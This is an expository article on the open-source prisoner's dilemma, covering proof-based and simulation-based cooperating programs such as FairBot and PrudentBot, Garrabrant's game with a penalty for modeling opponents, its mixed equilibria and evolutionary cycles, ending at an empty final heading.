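# The Prisoner's Dilemma Between Programs That Must Pay to Model Each Other

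## Programs that examine each other before they play

In an open-source game, or program game, each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing a move. This lets two programs cooperate where two ordinary players would betray each other. But predicting what another program will do takes effort, and the question is how much of the cooperation remains when that effort reduces a program's payoff.

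The usual test case is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so game theorists say that defecting dominates. Two players who each look after their own payoff therefore end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that each player only has to know their own payoffs to see that defecting is better, and need not assume that the other is rational.

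In this version of the game, the players submit programs instead of moves. X(Y) is the move that program X makes when it receives the code of program Y, and the players' payoffs depend on X(Y) and Y(X). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by replacing only their own. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, add the condition that every permitted program must halt with a move against every other, since otherwise some payoffs would be undefined. They also show that the old equilibrium remains alongside the better ones that reading code adds. Two copies of DefectBot, the program that defects without looking at its opponent, are still a program equilibrium.

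### Cooperating with copies

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects against it and that player gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

R. Preston McAfee found this solution in 1984, J. V. Howard found it independently in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea "program equilibrium" in 2004. Tennenholtz also showed that any combination of payoffs the game can produce is possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what they could secure while the other punished them. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a lopsided example in Daniel Filan's 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, in which one player always cooperates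 and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first player accepts this because any deviation brings permanent defection and a payoff of 1 at most.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. Two copies will defect against each other if one has an extra space or a comment, or if one states the same rule in a different order, as in "if the codes differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Howard wrote the program in BASIC and McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory. The first two published solutions to the problem would therefore have defected against each other. A programmer could attach a list of acceptable partners, but would have to think of every partner in advance.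 Two people can avoid the difficulty by agreeing beforehand on the exact text to submit, but if they write their programs separately, the texts will almost certainly differ.

### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to construct such programs. The basic one, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs because a number can encode a program, so a claim about the program's output becomes a claim about numbers.

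Write □p for "PA proves p", and C for cooperation. FairBot's definition is then

FB(X) = C if and only if □[X(FB) = C].

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates too, so no opponent can exploit it as long as PA proves only true statements. The proof is trivial for CooperateBot, which cooperates without examining its opponent. No such proof exists for DefectBot, so FairBot defects against it.

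It is much less obvious that two FairBots can cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and neither is instructed to go first, so both searches seem certain to fail, leaving both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, without giving them hints. All of them got it wrong at first, as did Critch.

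The two FairBots cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In words: if PA proves that "a proof of p would make p true", then PA proves p itself. In symbols:

□(□p → p) → □p

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if p is provable, p is true" only when it also proves p. It therefore cannot prove in general that the statements it proves are true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that when p is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

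Suppose two FairBots are written separately. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the programs' definitions, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof that one cooperates makes the other cooperate.
2. So PA proves that if A and B are both provable, A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. Hence PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
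4. That is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in the place of p. So PA proves "A and B".

The proof exists, both searches find it, and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first obtained the result in an unpublished draft. Two FairBots form a program equilibrium, because a player who switched to another program could earn more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which cannot happen. The two programs no longer have to match in spacing, comments or programming language, and they can even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems. Duclaux and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check that FairBots cooperate when they limit the length of the proofs they consider, as any real program must.

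None of the four steps involves payoffs, however, so the same reasoning can also lead programs to defect. The mirror image of FairBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs also swaps them in the outcome. Since two FairBots cooperate, two of the mirror-image programs defect. In each case, both programs take the action they try to prove the other will take, so the programmer has to choose the right action for them to try to prove.

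FairBot's defect is that it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a real fault, and argue that kindness towards a CooperateBot seems natural only because we imagine a person in its place. They compare CooperateBot to a common cold virus that does not mutate into something nastier. On a suitable reading of the payoffs, the virus cooperates with its host unconditionally, but people don't feel obliged to infect their friends in return. Oesterheld is less sure. He says in the interview with Filan that a clever opponent might have picked CooperateBot at random from several programs, so that the others can punish whoever exploits it.

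PrudentBot does exploit CooperateBot. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. Barasz and colleagues show that some check of how the opponent acts toward a third program is necessary for modal agents, which are programs defined by a formula about what can be proved of the opponent's behaviour. A modal agent that checks only how the opponent acts toward the agent itself cannot provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with such an agent, so its formula gives the same answer for both.

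PrudentBot's second search has to use a stronger system than the first, PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. If the opponent is FairBot, it defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, including "DefectBot cooperates", so a FairBot relying on one would cooperate with DefectBot. A proof that FairBot defects is thus also a proof that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 has that consistency as an axiom, so the proof takes only a line or two. The same difficulty arises when PrudentBot examines another PrudentBot, and a version that ran both searches in PA would fail to cooperate with itself. With PA+1, the second search succeeds, and Löb's theorem settles the first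 as before.

The table shows how the four programs fare against one another. Each cell gives the moves of the row program and the column program (C for cooperate, D for defect), then their payoffs in the same order.

| | CooperateBot (CB) | DefectBot (DB) | FairBot (FB) | PrudentBot (PB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CB** | C, C: 2, 2 | C, D: 0, 3 | C, C: 2, 2 | C, D: 0, 3 |
| **DB** | D, C: 3, 0 | D, D: 1, 1 | D, D: 1, 1 | D, D: 1, 1 |
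| **FB** | C, C: 2, 2 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 2, 2 | C, C: 2, 2 |
| **PB** | D, C: 3, 0 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 2, 2 | C, C: 2, 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column and better in the first.

### Cooperating by simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it is hard to prove things about an opponent such as a large neural network. Running the opponent is easier, so a program could run it, see what it does, and copy it. But when two programs of this kind meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer.

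*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) stops the loop with a program called Grounded FairBot, which cooperates with some small probability q without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the calls still nest inside each other, but each new call has a chance q of ending the chain. The last program called cooperates, and each earlier one copies that result. The length of the chain is random, but both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares Grounded FairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

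The chain has exactly n program runs with probability q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, because it must continue after the first n − 1 coin flips and stop after the next. The average length is 1/q, so when q is 1 per cent, a game takes a hundred runs on average, counting the program that made the first call.

A larger q would shorten the chain, but it would also let defectors earn more. DefectBot earns 3 with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2q. This must not exceed the 2 that players earn from mutual cooperation, so q can be at most 1/2. (*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a corresponding limit of 2/3 for slightly different payoffs.) At q = 1/2, the average chain is still two runs long, and a player earns no more by cooperating than by defecting. With three players, the coin may not be enough to end the simulations. If each program runs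 both of the others whenever the coin does not stop it, each run starts 2(1 − q) new ones on average, so for small q the calls multiply faster than they end.

Oesterheld shows in the 2022 note that grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other. PrudentBot needs an adjustment because grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance. PrudentBot will cooperate with grounded FairBot if it requires a proof only that its opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability, rather than with certainty.

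In the 2026 interview, Filan suggested to Oesterheld that all this calling back and forth seems wasteful. Two proof-based FairBots only need time to find one proof, whereas two grounded FairBots take longer the smaller q is. Oesterheld basically agreed and suggested a remedy. A compiler (software that translates a program into a form the machine can run, and often makes it more efficient) could analyse the two programs first. If it recognised both as grounded FairBots, it could draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result without making any calls. Here the result is cooperation, copied some number of times, so nothing would need to be run.

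Oesterheld stressed that such an analyser would look for a few specific patterns and would not be a general proof searcher. It would therefore need little computation, but it would save time only on opponents it recognised. Filan's version of the shortcut, a direct comparison of source codes, would again face the problem of the extra space. An analyser that recognised more ways of writing the same program would need more computation.

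The computation a program does to examine its opponent, whether by proof, simulation or compiler, does not itself affect anyone's score. In the program game as Oesterheld defines it, the payoffs depend only on the two moves, and most of the results above share that assumption. *Modal combat*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, explicitly gives the players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no real program could always settle. Barasz and colleagues concede that even the finite versions of their programs might need intractably long computations. A FairBot that searches through a million proofs and a CooperateBot that examines nothing both get 2 when they meet a FairBot, so the player who submitted the searching program has no reason to switch. Any modeling penalty (a deduction from the score for examining the opponent), however small, breaks that tie in CooperateBot's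 favour.

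## Garrabrant's game: what a small modeling penalty does to equilibrium

In 2018 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a version of the open-source prisoner's dilemma that penalizes programs for modeling each other. Players submit modal agents and earn the same payoffs as before, minus a modeling penalty, ε, for each level of their program's depth. A program's depth is the number of levels of nested provability claims in its formula or the depth of the deepest program it tests its opponent against, whichever is larger.

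CooperateBot and DefectBot don't search for proofs, so they have depth 0 and incur no penalty. FairBot searches for a proof about its opponent's move, which gives it depth 1 and a penalty of ε. PrudentBot has depth 2 and a penalty of 2ε because of its second test, which uses PA+1 to check that the opponent defects against DefectBot. In terms of PA alone, this test searches for a proof that "if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, PA proves a contradiction", which nests one claim about provability inside another.

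### Why two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium

Against FairBot, a second FairBot now earns 2 − ε, while CooperateBot earns the full 2. No program can earn more than 2 against FairBot, so a player should switch to CooperateBot. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, which earns 3. The best reply to DefectBot is another DefectBot, since both players get 1 and any deeper program would incur a penalty for the same result.

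PrudentBot doesn't help. It defects against CooperateBot, so its opponent has to pay for some depth in order to cooperate with it, but FairBot manages this for ε while a second PrudentBot pays 2ε. FairBot is the best reply to PrudentBot as long as ε is below 1. (Garrabrant gives a limit of 1/2, which is stricter than necessary.)

PrudentBot therefore loses to FairBot, FairBot to CooperateBot, and CooperateBot to DefectBot. However small ε is, the four programs have only one pure equilibrium (one in which each player submits a single program), and in it both players submit DefectBot.

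Two CliqueBots would still be in equilibrium under a small penalty for comparing their texts, because a player who submitted anything else would get at most 1. But CliqueBot isn't allowed in this game because it isn't a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they always behave alike, and CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that has an extra space in its text.

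### The mixture that restores cooperation

Players can also choose their programs at random. Suppose a player's opponent submits DefectBot with probability d, CooperateBot with probability c, FairBot with probability f and PrudentBot with probability p. The player's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Program submitted | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 + 2c |
| CooperateBot | 2c + 2f |
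| FairBot | 2 − d − ε |
| PrudentBot | 1 + 2c + f + p − 2ε |

FairBot, for example, gets 1 from DefectBot and 2 from everything else, and then pays ε.

In a mixed equilibrium, all the programs a player might submit must give the player the same expected payoff, or the player would drop the ones that gave less. Suppose neither player ever submits DefectBot, so c, f and p add up to 1.

1. CooperateBot then earns 2 − 2p and FairBot earns 2 − ε. These are equal when p = ε/2.
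2. PrudentBot earns 2 + c − 2ε. This equals FairBot's payoff when c = ε.
3. FairBot takes up the remaining probability, 1 − 3ε/2.

Every program in the mixture earns 2 − ε, the same as two FairBots would get. DefectBot would earn 1 + 2ε, which is less as long as ε is below 1/3. Garrabrant had assumed mutual DefectBot would be the only equilibrium. Even after beginning to doubt this, Garrabrant expected a good equilibrium to require infinitely many programs.

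With ε = 0.1, players submit PrudentBot 5 per cent of the time, CooperateBot 10 per cent and FairBot 85 per cent. Each player averages 1.9, and a DefectBot would get only 1.2. All matches end in mutual cooperation except those between CooperateBot and PrudentBot, which make up 1 per cent of the total.

CooperateBot free-rides on FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so DefectBot does badly, and CooperateBot benefits without incurring a modeling penalty. FairBot in turn free-rides on PrudentBot, which incurs a penalty for the extra level of modeling needed to catch CooperateBots. This pattern might seem to require a third kind of program to punish FairBots for failing to punish CooperateBots, a fourth to punish programs that fail to punish FairBots, and so on.

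The regress stops because PrudentBot gains by punishing CooperateBots. It scores 3 against a CooperateBot, while FairBot scores 2. When one opponent in ten is a CooperateBot, this extra point adds an average of 0.1 per match, which equals the penalty for PrudentBot's second level of modeling. CooperateBot's gain and loss also cancel out. It saves 0.1 per match by not modeling its opponent, but loses 2 in the one match in twenty where it meets PrudentBot, which also averages 0.1 per match.

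### The other equilibria

Garrabrant's game also has two bad equilibria, each worth 1 to both players. In one, both always submit DefectBot. In the other, each submits FairBot with probability ε and DefectBot otherwise. A FairBot gains 1 when it meets another FairBot, which happens just often enough to offset its penalty.

If ε is below 1/4, there are no others among the four programs. CooperateBot and DefectBot earn the same only when the opponent submits FairBot exactly half the time, and then PrudentBot earns at least 1/2 − 2ε more than either. So no player mixes CooperateBot with DefectBot. That leaves three cases:

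- If neither player uses CooperateBot, PrudentBot has nothing to exploit and FairBot does the same job for less. Only DefectBot and FairBot remain, which gives the two bad equilibria.
- If only one player uses CooperateBot, that player's mixture contains nothing but CooperateBot and FairBot. The other player would then never submit FairBot, since CooperateBot gets the same cooperation free. This leaves only DefectBot and PrudentBot for the other player, and CooperateBot earns 0 against both.
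- If both use CooperateBot, neither uses DefectBot. Both must also use FairBot, because without it DefectBot would beat CooperateBot, and PrudentBot, because without it CooperateBot would beat FairBot. The result is the good mixture.

At ε = 1/4 the argument against mixing CooperateBot with DefectBot fails. A commenter on Garrabrant's post found an equilibrium that uses all four programs when ε is between 1/4 and 1/3. Putting the commenter's probabilities into the payoff formulas gives every program the same payoff, 1 + 2ε, as an equilibrium requires. The same formulas yield another equilibrium that contains no PrudentBot and lasts until ε = 1/2. Neither Garrabrant nor the commenter mentions it.

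| DefectBot | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Payoff to each player | Range of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | any |
| 1 − ε | 0 | ε | 0 | 1 | up to 1/2 |
| 0 | ε | 1 − 3ε/2 | ε/2 | 2 − ε | up to 1/3 |
| 1 − 3ε | ε | 1/2 | 2ε − 1/2 | 1 + 2ε | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 | 0 | 2 − 2ε | 1/4 to 1/2 |

At ε = 0.3, the good mixture gives a payoff of 1.7 and leads to mutual cooperation in 91 per cent of matches. The four-program mixture gives 1.6 and leads to mutual cooperation in 75 per cent. The two mixtures coincide at ε = 1/3, where DefectBot's share of the four-program mixture falls to zero. Above 1/3, the good mixture is no longer an equilibrium, and the highest payoff in any remaining equilibrium is 2 − 2ε.

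### Could another modal agent do better?

A player could choose a program other than these four, but Garrabrant proved that no modal agent earns more than 2 − ε against the good mixture. Most of the alternatives are easy to rule out. CooperateBot and DefectBot are the only programs of depth 0. PrudentBot makes the best possible move against every program in the mixture, so no program of depth 2 or more can earn more than it does.

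A better program would therefore have depth 1. It would have to defect against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, while still reaching mutual cooperation with FairBot. At ε = 0.1, a depth-1 program that exploited CooperateBot but got only 1 from FairBot would earn at most 1.15, which is too little to do better.

Garrabrant shows that no such program exists. Call the supposed program X.

1. For FairBot to cooperate, PA must prove that X cooperates with FairBot. PA+1 proves this too, and since X has only one level, PA+1 can also work out that X defects against CooperateBot.
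2. Imagine that PA proved its own inconsistency. PA would then prove that every statement has a proof, including "this opponent cooperates with FairBot", whoever the opponent was. It would follow in PA that FairBot cooperates with everyone.
3. A program with one level responds only to what PA proves about its opponent's moves. In the imagined case, PA would prove the same things about FairBot as about CooperateBot, and X would have to treat them alike.
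4. PA+1 can carry out this reasoning, and it also proves that X treats them differently. So PA+1 proves that the imagined case is false, in other words that PA does not prove its own inconsistency.
5. This amounts to saying that PA+1 is consistent. By Gödel's theorem PA+1 cannot prove that, so X does not exist.

Barasz and colleagues had found it necessary to test the opponent on a third program. Garrabrant's proof shows that this test is not enough without a second level of provability. A PrudentBot that ran both searches in PA would have only one level, but it would defect against FairBot, the most common program in the mixture.

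The choice is even narrower among programs that have one level and don't test their opponent on a third program. In *Is there only one FairBot?*, an online discussion of modal agents, a commenter lists the four such programs that no opponent can exploit, counting logically equivalent formulas as one. Of these, only FairBot cooperates with itself.

The discoverer of the four-program mixture left open whether some other modal agent could beat it. Garrabrant's proof about depth-1 programs also shows that none can, so the mixture is an equilibrium among all modal agents. A depth-1 program that cooperates with CooperateBot earns no more than FairBot. One that exploits CooperateBot gets at most 1 from FairBot, and so at most 1/2 + 3ε overall, which is less than 1 + 2ε for every ε in the range.

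Garrabrant also conjectured, but did not prove, that mutual DefectBot is the only pure equilibrium among all modal agents. In any other pure equilibrium, the two programs would have to cooperate, since a player can always get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot. The conjecture rests on the lemma that if a program of depth n cooperates with another program of depth n, it also cooperates with some program of depth n − 1. A player could then keep the opponent's cooperation while reducing the modeling penalty by ε, so the original pair would not be in equilibrium.

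The lemma is false as worded. One counterexample, which is not in Garrabrant's post, is a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot and does not prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. This program has depth 1 and cooperates with FairBot, but defects against both depth-0 programs.

The counterexample does not refute the conjecture itself, because it is not in equilibrium with FairBot. To prove that the program cooperates with FairBot, PA would have to prove that something has no proof, which it cannot do. FairBot therefore defects and exploits the program. A corrected lemma might cover only programs that no opponent can exploit. Garrabrant had acknowledged that the original claim might be false and thought that, if so, a simple change to the penalties might repair it.

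### Other ways to measure the cost

Several commenters objected that depth is a strange thing to penalize. A computer spends its time finding and checking proofs, so the penalty might depend on their length. It might also depend on the opponent. It should be easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates, since its code is a single instruction, and harder to prove the same of another FairBot.

These are fair criticisms of the rule, but the good equilibrium doesn't depend much on it. Garrabrant's calculation can be repeated with arbitrary penalties, though neither the post nor the comments include this version. Let FairBot's penalty be a and PrudentBot's be b, with the other two still unpenalized. CooperateBot and FairBot earn the same when PrudentBot's share is a/2. FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same when CooperateBot's share is b − a. FairBot makes up the rest, and each player gets 2 − a.

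Among these four programs, then, the mixture is an equilibrium as long as PrudentBot's penalty b is larger than FairBot's penalty a, though not necessarily twice as large, and b is at most (1 + a)/2, so that neither player gains by switching to DefectBot. Suppose FairBot's penalty is 0.01 and PrudentBot's is twenty times as large, 0.2. The mixture is then 0.5 per cent PrudentBot, 19 per cent CooperateBot and 80.5 per cent FairBot, and each player gets 1.99. PrudentBot's penalty affects the share of CooperateBots but not the players' payoff. If PrudentBot's penalty were no larger than FairBot's, two PrudentBots would be in equilibrium and the players wouldn't need a mixture.

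When programs can search only for proofs up to a fixed length, there is good reason to expect PrudentBot to need more computation. FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test only if PrudentBot can prove that FairBot's own search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than the limit on FairBot's search, and how much longer is an open problem. They also consider a PrudentBot that uses the same limit as its opponent. If the proofs it needs don't fit within that limit, it defects against FairBot and its own copy.

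A PrudentBot with a higher limit could find those proofs, but its penalty would also rise. When a is tiny, b can be at most about 0.5, half of what players gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Replacing depth with proof length therefore doesn't change the structure of the equilibrium, but it makes it uncertain whether PrudentBot's penalty is small enough.

Letting the penalty vary with the opponent makes less difference. When penalties are small, nearly every opponent is a FairBot, so the penalty for examining FairBot almost entirely determines the mixture. Suppose the penalty ε is 0.1 against every opponent except CooperateBot, which FairBot can examine without penalty. FairBot's average penalty would fall only to about 0.09, and the mixture would barely change.

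A charge for choosing at random would disrupt equilibrium more than a modeling penalty does. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which sets out a general theory of games with costly computation, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which players pay to randomise. That game has no Nash equilibrium. A player who is indifferent between the moves avoids the charge by always playing the same one, and the opponent can then beat that move.

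Garrabrant's players can randomise without losing any payoff. If randomising reduced their payoff, the good mixture would no longer be an equilibrium, because all three of its programs earn 2 − ε and a player would do better by always submitting the same one. A population could still have the same proportions without anyone randomising if 5 per cent of its members always submitted PrudentBot, 10 per cent CooperateBot and 85 per cent FairBot.

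## What happens in a population that evolves

The good mixture is an equilibrium, but a population of programs won't necessarily settle there. Garrabrant simulated how a population would evolve if programs met at random and became more common when they got higher payoffs.

The first simulation used the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games. At every step, each of the four types grew a little, in proportion to its numbers and its average payoff. A type's share of the population therefore grew at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average payoff. The model has no mutation, so a type that starts at zero stays there.

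A population of DefectBots is stable in this model. If a few FairBots appear, they rarely meet each other, so they lose more to the modeling penalty than they gain by cooperating. The mixture of DefectBots with a share ε of FairBots is unstable, because FairBots do better the more of them there are. The good mixture is also unstable, and after a small disturbance the population spirals slowly away from it.

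When ε was small, almost every starting population that contained all four types went into a large cycle. For most of each cycle, the population was nearly all FairBots, while the DefectBots dwindled to a tiny share. The smaller ε was, the fewer starting points led to defection. Garrabrant's evidence for the spiral and the cycle comes only from simulation.

### Why the population cycles

The table shows what happens when a few programs of one type join a population almost entirely of another type. Each entry is the newcomers' payoff minus the residents' payoff, so the newcomers spread if the entry is positive.

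| Newcomers | Among CB | Among FB | Among PB | Among DB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CB** | 0 | ε | −(2 − 2ε) | −1 |
| **FB** | −ε | 0 | ε | −ε |
| **PB** | 1 − 2ε | −ε | 0 | −2ε |
| **DB** | 1 | −(1 − ε) | −(1 − 2ε) | 0 |

The cycle has three steps.

1. CooperateBots spread among FairBots, because they get the same cooperation without the penalty. Their advantage is only ε, so this takes a long time.
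2. PrudentBots spread among CooperateBots by exploiting them. Their advantage is 1 − 2ε, so this happens much faster.
3. When the CooperateBots have almost gone, the PrudentBots have nobody left to exploit. FairBots get the same cooperation for a smaller penalty and replace them.

The population is then nearly all FairBots again, and the few remaining CooperateBots start to spread.

### Why the spiral widens

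A simulation moves in short straight steps, which drift outward when the path curves, so it can show a spiral even if the true path is a closed loop. A calculation that is not in Garrabrant's post shows that the true path does spiral here.

CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which each spreads among one of the others and loses ground to the third. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives a theorem for such games, due to Zeeman. It depends on the determinant of the payoff table after subtracting a constant from each column to make the diagonal zero. This subtraction doesn't affect the dynamics, because it changes every type's payoff by the same amount. If the determinant is positive, a population that contains all three types settles at a fixed mixture of them. If it is zero, the population follows a closed loop around that mixture.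 If it is negative, the population spirals outward, unless it starts exactly at the mixture.

The first three rows and columns of the table above already have this form. Their determinant is the product of the three advantages minus the product of the three disadvantages:

ε × (1 − 2ε) × ε − ε × (2 − 2ε) × ε = −ε²

The determinant is negative, so the spiral widens however small the penalty is. It is negative because, compared with mutual cooperation, a CooperateBot loses 2 when a PrudentBot exploits it, and the PrudentBot gains only 1. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were more than 4, instead of 3, the determinant would be positive and a population of these three programs would settle at the mixture.

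The spiral looks slow because the distance from the mixture grows at a rate of only ε²/4, while each circuit takes roughly 2π/ε. The distance grows by about 19 per cent per circuit when ε is 0.1 and by 1.6 per cent when ε is 0.01.

As the circuits move outward, the population comes closer to consisting of a single type at each stage, and each circuit takes longer. The rates in the table determine how much longer. While PrudentBots dominate, CooperateBots shrink at a rate of 2 − 2ε, and they later recover at a rate of only ε. The FairBot stage therefore lasts (2 − 2ε)/ε times as long as the PrudentBot stage, or 18 times as long when ε is 0.1. In late circuits, FairBots dominate for a fraction 1 − ε of the time, which fits what Garrabrant saw. Each of these circuits takes about 2.25 times as long as the one before, so the cycle never exactly repeats.

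### How PrudentBot keeps defection down

DefectBots can exploit CooperateBots as easily as PrudentBots can, and they spread among them slightly faster, at a rate of 1 compared with 1 − 2ε. PrudentBots become common first only because far more of them survive the long FairBot stage, when their share shrinks at a rate of ε and the DefectBots' share shrinks at 1 − ε. When ε is 0.1, the DefectBots' share halves nine times in the time it takes the PrudentBots' share to halve once.

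PrudentBot and DefectBot both get 3 from a CooperateBot, but PrudentBot also gets 2 from a FairBot or another PrudentBot, where DefectBot gets 1. PrudentBot therefore earns more than DefectBot whenever FairBots and PrudentBots together make up more than 2ε of the population, no matter how many CooperateBots there are. FairBot gets only 2 from a CooperateBot, so it earns more than DefectBot only if FairBots and PrudentBots together outnumber CooperateBots by more than ε of the population.

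These thresholds also help explain why fewer starting points lead to defection when ε is small. Without CooperateBots, a combined share of FairBots and PrudentBots just above ε is enough for FairBots to gain on DefectBots.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) remarks that PrudentBots might eliminate CooperateBots, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. It suggests studying a population of CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots in which PrudentBots pay for their additional proof search. In 2018, Garrabrant had simulated an idealised version in which programs can search through infinitely many proofs. DefectBots do fare worse in that version when there are fewer CooperateBots, since a DefectBot earns 1 plus twice the CooperateBots' share of the population. But PrudentBots never eliminate CooperateBots permanently,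 because once CooperateBots are rare, FairBots replace the PrudentBots and the CooperateBots return.

Without PrudentBot, the outcome is much worse, because nearly every starting population ends as all DefectBots. CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot have a mixed equilibrium, but it is also unstable. The distance from it grows at a rate of ε/4, ten times as fast as in the good mixture when ε is 0.1. CooperateBots still spread among FairBots, and DefectBots still spread among CooperateBots, but no type spreads among DefectBots. FairBots may recover a few times while they are common enough to meet each other, but eventually there are too few of them to recover again.

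### Newcomers that choose the best reply

Garrabrant's second simulation began with a few programs of each type. At each step one newcomer joined, adopted whichever program would earn the most against the existing population, and kept it permanently. Unless there were very few FairBots or PrudentBots at the start, different newcomers chose FairBot, PrudentBot or CooperateBot, and none chose DefectBot.

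This process is close to the "best response dynamics" that Hofbauer and Sigmund describe, in which a small fraction of a large population is always switching to the best reply. They report that in rock-paper-scissors games with a negative determinant, the population approaches a fixed loop called the Shapley triangle. For Garrabrant's game with ε = 0.1, their formula gives a triangle with the following corners.

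| Next best reply | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| PrudentBot | 10.6% | 84.7% | 4.7% |
| FairBot | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The good mixture (10, 85 and 5 per cent) lies inside this triangle, and the population circles it without ever getting far away. At least 98 per cent of matches end in mutual cooperation. A DefectBot would earn at most about 1.2, while the best reply would earn at least 1.9. During each circuit the population grows by a factor of 2.25, and nine in ten of the newcomers choose FairBot.

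The instability of the good mixture matters much less when newcomers choose their programs deliberately. Replicator dynamics can only multiply programs that are already present, so one that has become rare takes a long time to return. A newcomer can choose PrudentBot as soon as it is the best reply, even if hardly any PrudentBots are left. Garrabrant expected most other models of evolution to produce very little defection as well, but suggested that someone work out the dynamics mathematically and include more modal agents.

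### When rare types can die out

The replicator dynamics treat the population as infinitely large, so a type with a share of one in a billion can still grow back, but in a population of a thousand programs, a type that rare would have no members. Shares this small appear quickly in the late circuits. If PrudentBot's lowest share in one circuit is one in a thousand, its lowest share in the next is roughly one in five million (with ε = 0.1).

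The result then depends on which type dies out. If the CooperateBots disappear while PrudentBots dominate, FairBots take over and no remaining type can displace them. If the PrudentBots disappear while FairBots dominate, CooperateBots take over. Everyone then earns 2, which is more than in the good mixture, but a few DefectBots arriving later would spread through the whole population.

Mutation can bring lost types back. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma in finite populations with mutation, where players always defect, always cooperate or play tit for tat. The only strict equilibrium, in which any player who switched would do worse, is for everyone to always defect. The population nevertheless cycles from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. Imhof, Fudenberg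 and Nowak were most surprised that tit for tat can make up practically all of the population, averaged over time.

Tit for tat plays roughly the same role in this cycle as FairBot, although it relies on the opponent's past moves instead of the opponent's code. This cycle has no counterpart to PrudentBot, so it passes through defection each time, whereas Garrabrant's cycle goes from CooperateBots to PrudentBots and avoids defection.

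The model of Imhof and colleagues also suggests that defection might not be permanent in Garrabrant's game if the population is small. Suppose chance mutations turn some of a population of 100 DefectBots into FairBots. When ε is 0.01, two FairBots are enough to earn more than the DefectBots, because each has a 1 in 99 chance of meeting the other and gaining 1. When ε is 0.1, it takes eleven, so an escape from defection is much less likely.

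### Evolution without a modeling penalty

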